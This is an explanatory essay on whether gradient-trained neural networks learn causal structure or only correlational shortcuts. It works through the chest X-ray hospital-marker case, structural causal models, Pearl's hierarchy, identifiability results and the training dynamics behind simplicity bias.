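# Can gradient-trained models learn causal structure, or only correlational shortcuts?

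## What it means to learn causal structure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Causes and effects in the process that produced the examples leave correlations in the data. A network that has learned only the correlations can fit the examples as well as one that has learned the causes, and the difference between them tends to appear when conditions change.

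For example, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital, and then tested it on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

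Much of the pneumonia network's AUC of 0.931 came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the films from either site. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right, which often differs between sites. When the team scored the pneumonia network on one hospital's films at a time, where recognising the hospital is no help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

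The drop in Indiana could have had other explanations, since Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases and all its films came from outpatients. The team therefore built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how far apart the pneumonia rates were at Mount Sinai and NIH. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on films from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

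Can a network trained this way learn the causal structure behind its data, including that a metal marker does not affect the lungs, or does it learn only correlations that predict well?

### A causal model of the X-rays

The case reduces to three variables: the hospital *H*, the style of marker on the film *M*, and whether the patient has pneumonia *P*. Suppose that half the films come from each hospital, that each hospital always uses its own marker, and that 9% of Mount Sinai's patients and 1% of NIH's have pneumonia, the rates in one of the artificial training sets. Three equations then generate the data:

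- *H* := Mount Sinai or NIH, by the toss of a coin
- *M* := the marker style of hospital *H*
- *P* := 1 (pneumonia) if *N* < *r*(*H*), otherwise 0

Here the noise *N* is a random number between 0 and 1 that stands for everything else about the patient, and *r*(*H*) is 0.09 for Mount Sinai and 0.01 for NIH.

A set of equations like this is called a structural causal model (SCM). Each equation gives one variable's value as a function of its direct causes and random noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an SCM as having four parts: the background variables (here the coin and *N*), the variables inside the model, the functions that determine their values, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The equations use the sign := because they run one way, from causes to effects. Swapping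 the marker does not move the patient to another hospital, even though the hospital determines the marker.

The causal graph is the diagram of the SCM, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For the X-rays it is *M* ← *H* → *P*. No arrow joins *M* and *P*, yet the two correlate, because *H* affects both. A common cause of this sort is a confounder. (To treat the hospital as a cause of pneumonia is shorthand for its mix of patients. Most of the Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.)

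An intervention sets a variable from outside the system. The intervention do(*M* = *m*) replaces the equation for *M* with the constant *m* and leaves the other equations unchanged. This removes the arrow from *H* to *M*, so the marker and the disease are no longer correlated. Observational data record the system running undisturbed, as in a hospital archive. Interventional data come from a system in which somebody sets a variable, as in a clinical trial that assigns the drug at random instead of leaving the choice to doctors.

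### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about such a system into three levels. Each level calls for a different kind of answer, even when the questions are worded similarly.

| Level | Question about the X-rays | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association ("seeing") | Among films with a Mount Sinai marker, how many patients have pneumonia? | 9%, against 1% for the NIH marker |
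| Intervention ("doing") | If technicians put a Mount Sinai marker on every film, how many patients would have pneumonia? | 5%, the same as with an NIH marker on every film |
| Counterfactual ("imagining") | This patient has pneumonia and a Mount Sinai marker on her film. Would she have been healthy with an NIH marker? | No |

The 5% is the average of the two hospitals' rates, since the marker no longer carries information about which hospital the patient came from. The counterfactual also requires inferring the noise value *N* for a particular patient. She is ill, so her *N* must be below 0.09. If we keep that value, change the marker, and run the equations again, she is still ill, because *M* does not occur in the equation for *P*.

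An apparent effect can vanish or change sign under intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented drug for which 74% of patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. In their model, doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom found only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug therefore goes mainly to people who already have a good chance of surviving. It improves their chances, but people without the resistance who take it all die.

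A model with only this population's survival records would recommend the drug, and more records of the same kind would not correct that. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level.

### How training works, and what it rewards

Training requires a measure of the network's error, called the loss. Zech and colleagues used cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over the films. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent computes which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, moves all the parameters a small step in those directions, and repeats this on the next batch of films. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, *L* the loss,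 ∇*L* its slope in each parameter and η the size of the step. The pneumonia network had 6,963,081 parameters. This procedure does not specify which features of the image the network should use, so the network can learn to use any feature that lowers the loss.

Using the marker lowers the training loss. In the three-variable example, a network that predicts the overall rate of 5% for every film has an average loss of 0.199, while one that uses the marker to predict 9% or 1% has a loss of 0.179. However, using the marker raises the loss at a new hospital that has the same marker as Mount Sinai but where 1% of patients have pneumonia. There, the network that uses the marker predicts 9% for everyone and has a loss of 0.117, compared with 0.081 for the network that ignores it.

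The marker is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the target in training but fails when conditions change, because it does not cause the target or because the link between them is not stable. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on. Many shifts amount to interventions, and *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) treats them as such, with each intervention changing some of the mechanisms that generate the data. But a new rule for which patients enter the dataset, for instance, is a selection effect and has no natural reading as an intervention on a variable.

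A feature can be useful without being a cause. The shadow that pneumonia leaves on the lung is an effect of the disease, and a detector should use it, since infected lungs look much the same in Indiana as in New York. Other effects are less dependable. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. Zech and colleagues point out that a network might learn to detect the tube, do well on X-rays from many hospitals, and then miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

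Shortcuts can also come from real biological associations, not only from the equipment. Dawood, Branson and colleagues studied networks that infer molecular properties of tumours from microscope images. Their paper, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, reports that the networks' accuracy varies substantially with other properties of the same tumour. A University of Warwick release about this work from March 2026, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, gives the example of mutations in the cancer gene BRAF. These often occur together with microsatellite instability, a separate feature of the tumour, and a network can come to rely on the combination. It then predicts well only for patients in whom the two coincide.

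Larger models trained on more images have not solved the problem. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports that pretrained image models need fewer examples and perform better overall, but still learn shortcuts. It also notes that if disease rates differ between groups in the training data, a well-calibrated model has to reflect the difference. The model that uses the marker is therefore not wrong by the standard of the training loss. Predicting from the marker may also be easier than predicting from the lungs. This matters because gradient descent can let a simple spurious feature suppress a more complex real one, as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for a small network.

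### Three tests

The claim that a network "has learned causal structure" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own evidence.

The most direct test is an intervention test, which changes a variable in a way that did not occur in training and checks whether the network's outputs are still right. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays by swapping the left–right markers between a positive and a negative film. Moving a marker does not affect the patient, so the predicted odds of disease should not change. But the odds rose when a film received the kind of marker more common among positive cases, and fell when it received the other kind. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

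How much a pass on this test shows depends on the range of changes tested. DeGrave and colleagues' networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals, and some of the remaining performance still came from shortcuts. Cues such as the patient's sex and position can also be read from the new hospitals' X-rays, so a network can keep using them there undetected. Accuracy at one more hospital is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using shortcuts.

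A graph test asks whether one can extract the right causal graph from the network's weights or from its sensitivities, meaning how strongly each output responds to each input. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained a network to forecast several time series at once. They then estimated how much the forecast for one series depends on each past value of the others, and drew arrows for the strongest dependences. Their proof that this recovers the true graph needs assumptions about the world as well as about the network:

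- no hidden variable creates a false link between a series and something that does not cause it;
- no series affects another within the same time step;
- the network sees far enough back to include every direct cause;
- no two influences cancel exactly.

The third and most demanding meaning requires an internal model. The network must contain information about the states and rules of the process behind the data, and it must use that information to produce its outputs. Researchers often look for the information with a probe, a simple predictor trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but to show that the network uses it, researchers also have to alter the activations and see whether the outputs change accordingly.

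### Passing one test and failing another

A network can have a readable causal graph and still be wrong about interventions. In the X-ray example, suppose we replace the true graph with the chain *H* → *M* → *P*, so that the marker sets the pneumonia rate at 9% or 1%. Since each hospital always uses its own marker, the chain produces exactly the same archive of films as the true model. But it predicts that putting a Mount Sinai marker on every film would give 9% of patients pneumonia, when the true figure is 5%. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies networks built as SCMs, with one small network per equation, which can in principle represent any SCM over variables with finitely many values. It proves that even for these networks, matching the observational data exactly almost never guarantees correct answers about interventions unless the builder adds assumptions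 about the structure.

A network can pass an intervention test without learning a causal graph. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect artery disease in images from two scanners of the same model. When one scanner had supplied more of the sick patients in the training data, accuracy fell if that link weakened or reversed in the test data. When scanner and disease were unrelated in training, accuracy held steady whatever the link in the test data. The networks trained this second way pass an intervention test, at least for this one kind of change, but ignoring the scanner is enough to pass it. Richens and Everitt proved, however, that if an agent does well across a sufficiently large and varied set of changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment from its behaviour.

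The same experiment suggests that a network may not use all the information available in its input. Even after Bender and colleagues had corrected the images for known scanner faults, a network trained to identify the scanner did so with an AUC of 1.0, yet the steady disease classifier apparently did not rely on that information. Similarly, a probe that can identify the scanner or hospital from a network's internal representations does not establish that the network uses that information.

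A correct graph also doesn't prove that the network has an internal model. Wang and colleagues' theorem is about the predicted distribution, and they note that any model that fits this distribution well would work as well as theirs. The arrows describe how outputs depend on inputs, so they don't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to a graph or to the mechanisms the arrows represent.

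### The word "causal" in "causal attention"

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence by attention, in which each position draws information from other positions. In "causal attention", a mask stops every position from drawing on later ones, so a network learning to predict the next word cannot copy it from the input. *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (Sander and Peyré, 2024) uses "causal transformer" in this sense, for models that predict the next item from only past and current items.

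The mask enforces order. If a hospital record lists the marker before the diagnosis, a transformer with causal attention can predict the diagnosis from the marker. In Wang and colleagues' forecaster, the mask ensures that no causal arrow runs backwards in time, but the arrows themselves have to come from the data and the assumptions. Wang and colleagues also do not infer causes from the attention weights, because deep networks mix information between positions so thoroughly that a large weight need not mean a large effect on the output.

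## What the training data can determine

A network can recover the causes behind its data only if the data, or assumptions added to them, favour the true causes over the alternatives. With two correlated variables, the data and assumptions may not favour the true causes.

Let *X* and *Y* be two measurements with mean 0. In model A, *X* causes *Y*:

- *X* := *N*₁
- *Y* := 0.8*X* + *N*₂

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian (bell-curve distributed), with variance 1 for *N*₁ and 0.36 for *N*₂. Model B keeps the same numbers but reverses the causal direction, with *Y* := *N*₁ and *X* := 0.8*Y* + *N*₂.

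In model A, the variance of *Y* is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of *X* and *Y* is 0.8. Swapping *X* and *Y* gives the same values for model B. Means, variances and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models produce the same distribution of data. In both, *Y* averages 1.6 among cases where *X* is observed to be 2. But the intervention do(*X* = 2) gives *Y* a mean of 1.6 in model A and 0 in model B, where *X* has no influence on *Y*.

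If a confounder is possible, even more causal models fit the same data. In model C, an unrecorded Gaussian variable *H*, with variance 1, affects both measurements: *X* := 0.9*H* + noise of variance 0.19, and *Y* := *H* − 0.1*X* + noise of variance 0.17. The variances are again 1 and the covariance 0.8, but raising *X* now lowers *Y*.

| Model | Average *Y* when we see *X* = 2 | Average *Y* when we set *X* = 2 |
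|---|---|---|
| A: *X* → *Y* | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| B: *Y* → *X* | 1.6 | 0 |
| C: hidden *H* affects both, *X* → *Y* | 1.6 | −0.2 |

Suppose we train a network to predict *Y* from *X* using squared-error loss. Under all three models, the best prediction is 0.8*X* and the loss levels off at 0.36. Any batch of training pairs is equally probable under all three, so the training run, from the first gradient to the final weights, does not depend on which model is true. A million more pairs would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise.

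### Chains, forks and colliders

A third variable only sometimes helps. In an example by Bareinboim and colleagues, three variables are each 0 or 1. In the chain *X* → *Z* → *Y*, a coin toss decides *X*, then *Z* copies *X* with a 10% chance of error, and *Y* copies *Z* with a 20% chance of error. We can also start with a coin toss for *Y* and run the chain backwards, or start with a coin toss for *Z* in the fork *X* ← *Z* → *Y*. If the error rates on the two links stay the same, each combination of values has the same probability in all three versions. But if we set *X* to 1, *Y* equals 1 in 74% of cases in the forward chain and in 50% of cases in the backward chain and the fork.

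All three graphs imply that *X* and *Y* correlate, and that they become independent once we know *Z*. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, so no test of independence can distinguish them.

The collider *X* → *Z* ← *Y* implies the opposite pattern. A flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated faults, and either can stop a car from starting. But among cars that won't start, a good battery makes an empty tank more likely. If two variables are independent in general but dependent given a third, the third is not a cause of either. This inference assumes faithfulness, which means that no independence in the data comes from effects that happen to cancel exactly.

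Without hidden variables, two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes have no arrow between them. A collider needs three variables, so independence tests can't distinguish *X* → *Y* from *Y* → *X*.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one of Pearl's levels almost never settle the questions at a higher level, a result known as the causal hierarchy theorem. For a given SCM, the intervention level "collapses" to the association level if every SCM over the same variables that matches its observational data also matches its answers about interventions. Correlations would then answer every question about interventions. They showed that the SCMs for which any level collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero.

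A set of measure zero takes up no volume, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. The line contains points, but a point chosen at random from the sheet has probability 0 of being on it. Likewise, for an SCM drawn from any smooth distribution, the probability that a level collapses is 0.

Observational data alone never fully determine the effects of interventions. If the variables are statistically dependent, one can always build another SCM that matches the data exactly but in which a single hidden cause produces all the variables, and intervening on one leaves the rest unchanged. Nor does a lack of correlation show that an intervention would have no effect. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, treatment and recovery are uncorrelated in the records and half of all patients recover, yet treating everyone would raise recovery to 75%.

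The "almost" matters only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Suppose half of all patients would survive only with a drug and the other half only without it. A trial would show 50% survival in both the treated and untreated groups, the same result as for a drug that does nothing when half of patients survive anyway. But a treated patient who died would have lived without the first drug, and would still have died without the second. Experiments can settle such counterfactual questions in exceptional systems, such as one where *Y* always copies *X* exactly.

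The theorem also applies to more powerful networks. Xia and colleagues proved that observational data almost never single out the right network, even among networks that can reproduce the true SCM at all three levels. A larger family of networks contains the true model but also more rivals that fit the data perfectly. Collecting more observational data can't eliminate these rivals.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) puts a lower limit on the resulting error. If two models fit the data but disagree about a share *d* of the possible interventions, any learner that has only those data must expect, in the worst case, to be wrong on a share of at least *d*/2 of the interventions. Similarly, in the Gaussian example, do(*X* = 2) gives 1.6 in model A and 0 in model B, so a learner that has to cover both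 can do no better than to answer 0.8, which is off by 0.8 either way.

The same team tested image classifiers on pictures of three coloured handwritten digits, in which the ink's hue tracked the digit's size. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from labels based on shape for 26% of the edits. Labels based on hue differed from the shape labels just as often.

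### What breaks the tie, and at what price

Causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference*. An effect or a graph is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together fix it uniquely. Several assumptions can provide identifiability for *X* and *Y*, and explicit causal discovery algorithms use them.

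**Non-Gaussian noise.** Keep model A's equations, but let *X* be ±1 and the noise ±0.6, with each sign equally likely. The variances and covariance stay the same, and the best straight-line prediction of *X* from *Y* is still 0.8*Y*. But the size of the error now depends on *Y*. It is 0.12 when *Y* is ±1.4 and 0.84 when *Y* is ±0.2, so no model of the form *X* := 0.8*Y* + independent noise could have produced these data. In general, linear models with independent noise fit in both directions only if everything is Gaussian. Inferring the direction this way requires assuming that the relationship is linear and that there is no confounder. It also takes a lot of data if the noise is nearly Gaussian.

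A flexible network does not impose this assumption on its own. It can represent *X* as a function of *Y* and noise whose size varies with *Y*, and so fit the data perfectly in the wrong causal direction. We can identify the direction only because we have ruled out such models.

**Nonlinear effects with additive noise.** If *Y* := *X*³ + noise, the direction is identifiable even when the noise is Gaussian. The curve's slope is 12 at *X* = 2 and 0.75 at *X* = 0.5, so the same small amount of noise in *Y* disturbs an estimate of *X* about 16 times as much at 0.5 as at 2. The error therefore again varies with *Y*. The test can fail or indicate the wrong direction if the noise grows with *X* instead of simply adding to the effect, or if a confounder is present.

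**Equal noise variances.** If *X* and *Y* receive equal amounts of noise, the effect has the larger variance, because it has its own noise plus variation inherited from the cause. Comparing variances therefore identifies the cause even in the linear Gaussian case, but the answer depends on the units. If *Y* := 0.8*X* + noise and both noise variances are 1, *Y* has a variance of 1.64 and *X* of 1, so the comparison correctly picks *X* as the cause. Recording *X* in units a tenth the size raises its variance to 100, and the comparison then wrongly picks *Y*.

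**Time order.** If *X* takes its value before *Y* does, then *Y* cannot have caused *X*, which rules out model B. It does not rule out model C. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but forcing the needle down doesn't bring rain.

**Interventions.** An experiment that sets *X* at random distinguishes all three models, since raising *X* by 1 changes *Y* on average by 0.8 in model A, 0 in model B and −0.1 in model C. This requires access to the system. Khanzadeh and colleagues reduce the number of experiments by repeatedly choosing an intervention for which the remaining models' predictions differ and discarding the models that the result contradicts. On their digit classifiers, this took an average of 13.6 image edits per picture. The resulting guarantee covers untried interventions up to a set size, but only if the true model was among the candidates. When a classifier bypassed an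 internal unit that every candidate relied on, the guarantee could be invalid without any sign of it. Twenty random checks exposed 69% of those invalid guarantees.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) counts an action as an intervention on a variable *X* only if the agent chooses the value of *X* independently of *X*'s usual causes and noise. A doctor who gives a drug to the patients who look strongest does not meet this condition, so the records of those treatments remain confounded.

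If we record *H* and know the graph of model C, we can compare cases with the same *H* and recover the true slope of −0.1. For a common cause *Z* with a finite number of values, the formula is P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) P(*z*), summed over the values *z*. It averages the outcome rates across the values of *Z*, weighting each by that value's share of the whole population. Xia and colleagues build the graph into their networks by choosing which variables and noise terms each small network receives. Their algorithm then trains the networks to determine whether an effect is identifiable and, if it is, estimates it.

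The data may not suffice to test the causal graph. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, points out that if *Z* affects *X* and *Y*, and *X* affects *Y*, the graph connects every pair of variables, so it predicts no independence that data could contradict. The answer then depends entirely on the assumptions of the person who drew the graph.

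### Does training speed reveal the direction?

*Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (Tamim, 2026) proposes inferring causal direction from how quickly gradient descent converges. The method rescales both variables to variance 1, then trains one network to predict *Y* from *X* and another to predict *X* from *Y*. It picks the direction of the network whose squared error on held-out data falls below a threshold first. Tamim offers a proof for cases where the effect is a one-to-one nonlinear function of the cause plus noise.

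In simulations, the method was right in all 30 trials for a sine curve, all 30 for an exponential and 26 of 30 for a cubic. Without the rescaling, the cubic score was 6 of 30. On the Tübingen benchmark, which has 108 real pairs of variables whose causal direction is known, the method scored 96%, compared with 63% for a method that tests whether the errors are independent of the input.

It scored 0 of 30 on linear Gaussian data, where no choice of network or optimiser could have identified the causal direction. After rescaling, swapping *X* and *Y* leaves such data unchanged, so the two networks are solving the same problem. The successes therefore depend on nonlinearity and additive noise, which were already enough to identify the direction.

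Even under those assumptions, the proof fails. It requires the lowest achievable error to be higher in the reverse direction, but the derivation shows only that this error is below 1. Modifying the example with two-valued noise gives a counterexample. Let *Y* := 0.8*X*³ + noise, with *X* concentrated very near −1 and 1 and noise of −0.6 or 0.6. The effect is now nonlinear and one-to-one. The sign of *Y* almost always reveals *X*, so the error can fall nearly to zero in the reverse direction, but not below about 0.36 in the causal direction. Tamim used a threshold of 0.05, which only the reverse network can reach, so the method picks the wrong direction.

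The threshold matters in Tamim's own results too. In the cubic run that the paper plots, the causal network crossed the 0.05 threshold after 161 steps, while the reverse network levelled off just above it. The apparent difference in speed in that run is therefore a difference in the lowest error each network reached.

The method also fails in a case where the data contain the answer. When *Y* is the square of *X* plus noise, and *X* is symmetric around zero, the best prediction of *X* from *Y* is always zero. In one experiment, the reverse network learned this within 8 to 25 steps, and the method chose the wrong direction in all ten runs. (Another table in the paper lists 30 of 30 trials on a squared relationship as correct, though Tamim discounts them.) A test of whether the error is independent of the input would find the direction, because the spread of *X* around zero grows with *Y*,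 although Tamim attributes the failure to a lack of identifiability.

The Tübingen score is evidence that, in that collection, effects are often easier to predict from causes than causes are from effects. For most pairs, however, the two networks took about equally long, so the scores were close to zero. When two variables share a hidden cause but neither affects the other, the method has no output for that case.

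### Learning about interventions by reading

In 2018 Pearl concluded from the hierarchy that a system stays at the level of association if it optimises some property of observed data without reference to anything outside the data. In Pearl's words, "the nature of our objective function does not matter". This is true for a network trained on the pairs from model A or B, because any loss computed from the pairs has the same distribution under both models.

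Chang and Geng extend the argument to language models. If associational and interventional reasoning lead to the same output, neither next-word prediction loss nor a reward for correct answers can favour one over the other. They conclude that neither form of training introduces any information about interventions, but this holds only if the training data contain none. The sentence "we set *X* to 2, and *Y* averaged 1.6" is likely if model A is true and unlikely if model B is, so a network trained on many such reports lowers its loss by learning which model is right.

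In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue directly against Pearl that data can be passive, meaning the learner had no say in collecting them, and still be interventional. The experimental results in a scientific paper, for example, are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper.

Their main experiment used systems of five variables, *A* to *E*, with a new causal graph in every episode. An expert first intervened on each variable in turn, then chose the best intervention for raising a target variable. A network learned only to imitate records of the expert. In training, *D* never affected *E*, even indirectly, although confounders could make the two correlate. In the test, the main way to influence *E* was through *D*. The network carried out its own interventions, found the new link and earned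 close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched four simpler strategies, two of which used only correlations.

The result is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because the training records contained interventions and the network could run more of its own. Follow-up tests confirmed that it could not succeed at test time by observing alone. It had learned a procedure for finding causes by training on passive data. The graphs were small and had no cycles, and Lampinen and colleagues still expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

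Explanations in words can also teach a network which of several correlated features matters. In another of their experiments, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards alone could not determine which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape went on to choose by shape when the three features no longer coincided, and the same held for colour and texture. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, could apply an experimental strategy to a feature that had never been the relevant one in its four worked examples, but only when those examples included explanations or reasoning.

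Pearl later revised this argument in an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*. He said that the restrictions no longer hold when the data are text, because text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He still maintained that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own. It eventually solved a puzzle about a firing squad, but he expected it to need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He placed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, at "level one and three-fourths", because trying two actions separately does not show what a third, or both together, would do. The theorem does not settle these predictions about how trained networks generalise, but experiments that train networks on text describing interventions can test them.

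### What the theorem leaves open

Training data can narrow the range of possible answers to a causal question even when it can't determine the answer. In the X-ray example, half the films have a Mount Sinai marker, and 9% of those patients have pneumonia. If technicians put that marker on every film, nothing changes for these patients, who contribute 4.5 percentage points to the overall rate. Without further assumptions, the other half could all be healthy or all be ill. The pneumonia rate under this intervention must therefore lie between 4.5% and 54.5%, a range that includes the true rate of 5%. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise stress that their theorem does not rule out causal inference in general, since modest assumptions often make parts of the graph identifiable.

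The theorem also doesn't determine which of the models that fit the data a network will learn. In the Gaussian example, a preference for either direction is right in one world and wrong in the other. Real data may be less evenly balanced. If mechanisms in the world tend to be simple, a learner that favours simple mechanisms could be right more often than chance. But the same preference could lead it to rely on a hospital's metal marker instead of the shadow of an infection, because the marker is a simpler feature. When hue and shape both predict a digit perfectly, the data give no reason to prefer shape, so the choice depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the path that gradient descent takes.

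## Why gradient descent often settles on shortcuts

A network can settle on a shortcut because the shortcut makes its predictions more accurate, or because several features predict equally well and gradient descent reaches the shortcut first. Changing the optimiser can't remove a shortcut that lowers the loss, but it might change which of several equally predictive features the network learns.

### When the shortcut lowers the loss

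Suppose we want to predict *Y*, and the data include one of its causes, *C*, and one of its effects, *E*. *C* could be a patient's exposure to a virus, *Y* the severity of the illness, and *E* the drug dose doctors chose after examining the patient.

- *C* := noise of variance 1
- *Y* := *C* + noise of variance 1
- *E* := *Y* + noise of variance 0.25

The best prediction of *Y* from the cause alone is *C* itself, with a mean squared error of 1, the variance of the noise in *Y*. The effect, *E*, predicts *Y* more precisely because its noise has a variance of only 0.25. The best combination of the two weights each by the inverse of its noise variance, which gives weights of 1 for *C* and 4 for *E*. Dividing by their total of 5 gives the prediction 0.2*C* + 0.8*E*. Its mean squared error is 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.2, a fifth of the error from the cause alone.

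The squared-error loss is a bowl-shaped function of the two weights, with a single lowest point. Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches that point from any starting weights, as does any other working optimiser.

Now suppose the model moves to a hospital where doctors choose doses much less consistently, so that the noise in *E* has a variance of 25. The error of the combined prediction becomes 0.04 + 0.64 × 25 = 16.04, while the error from the cause alone is still 1. Other changes have different results:

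| Change after training | Error using *C* only | Error using 0.2*C* + 0.8*E* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 |
| Noise variance of *E* rises from 0.25 to 25 | 1 | 16.04 |
| Intervention do(*E* = 0) | 1 | 1.64 |
| Intervention do(*C* = 3) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Noise variance of *Y* rises from 1 to 4 | 4 | 0.32 |

Using the effect therefore hurts accuracy only if the mechanism that produces the effect changes by a fairly large amount. The combined prediction remains more accurate than prediction from *C* alone until the noise variance of *E* passes 1.5, six times its training value. If the noise in *Y* increases instead, using *E* limits the added error, because *E* reflects the extra variation and *C* does not. Data from a single environment don't show which mechanism will change, so some training methods compare several environments.

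### When several features fit equally well

When two features predict the label equally well, gradient descent tends to produce a model that relies on the simpler one. This is called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they could measure simplicity exactly. In a "linear" feature, one threshold separates the two classes. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five bands, so a classifier needs four thresholds. Either feature alone is enough for perfect accuracy.

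To find out which features a network used, the team replaced a feature's values with values drawn at random from other examples, which breaks the feature's link with the label. Randomizing the linear feature reduced the networks' ranking of examples to chance, while randomizing all the slab features at once left the ranking perfect. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, including a network of 2,000 hidden units trained on data with one linear feature and 249 slab features. Yet when the team removed the linear feature from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy.

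Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature, a 3-slab feature and many noise features. After training, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √*d* times as large as those on the slab feature, where *d* is the number of input features. The slab weights hardly move from their starting values.

In the first training steps, while all the weights are small, a weight grows roughly in proportion to the correlation between its feature and the label. The linear feature correlates strongly. The 3-slab feature is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other, and the −1 and 1 examples pull its weight in opposite directions. If they are equally common, the pulls cancel. The network would have to combine several hidden units to use the 3-slab feature, and the linear feature separates the classes before that happens.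 The theorem uses hinge loss, which is zero for any example classified correctly by a set margin, so most of the gradient then disappears.

The team found the same pattern in images. They placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, always pairing 0 with cars and 1 with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and randomising the photographs had no effect on their outputs. It is less clear here than in the slab experiments that the two features were equally predictive, since one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, reached only 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

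Researchers have since tried to make the idea of simplicity bias less dependent on specially built data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used such data because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition. They define the bias for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have it.

Gradient descent favours simple features, whether or not they are causes. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features tend to be simple. A hospital's metal marker fits this hypothesis, and *Learning the Wrong Lessons* documents another example in language models. When the training data link a subject area with a certain sentence structure, models learn the link, and it can override the meaning of a prompt. In OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the link lowered performance on questions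 about named entities. But if the cause were simple and the unstable correlate complicated, the same bias would favour the cause.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias affects which feature a network learns early, and gradient starvation can then keep it from learning the others. With cross-entropy loss, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−*yf*)), where *y* is the correct label, −1 or 1, and *f* is the network's output. The example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e^(*yf*)), which is the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. At the start, with *f* = 0, this factor is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised *yf* to 5, it is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. This equally weakens the example's effect on learning every other feature, however useful that feature might be on other examples.

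*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case where one feature occurs in every example of a class and another in only some of them. Learning the frequent feature lowers the loss on all the examples, including those that contain the rarer feature, which leaves little gradient for learning the rarer one.

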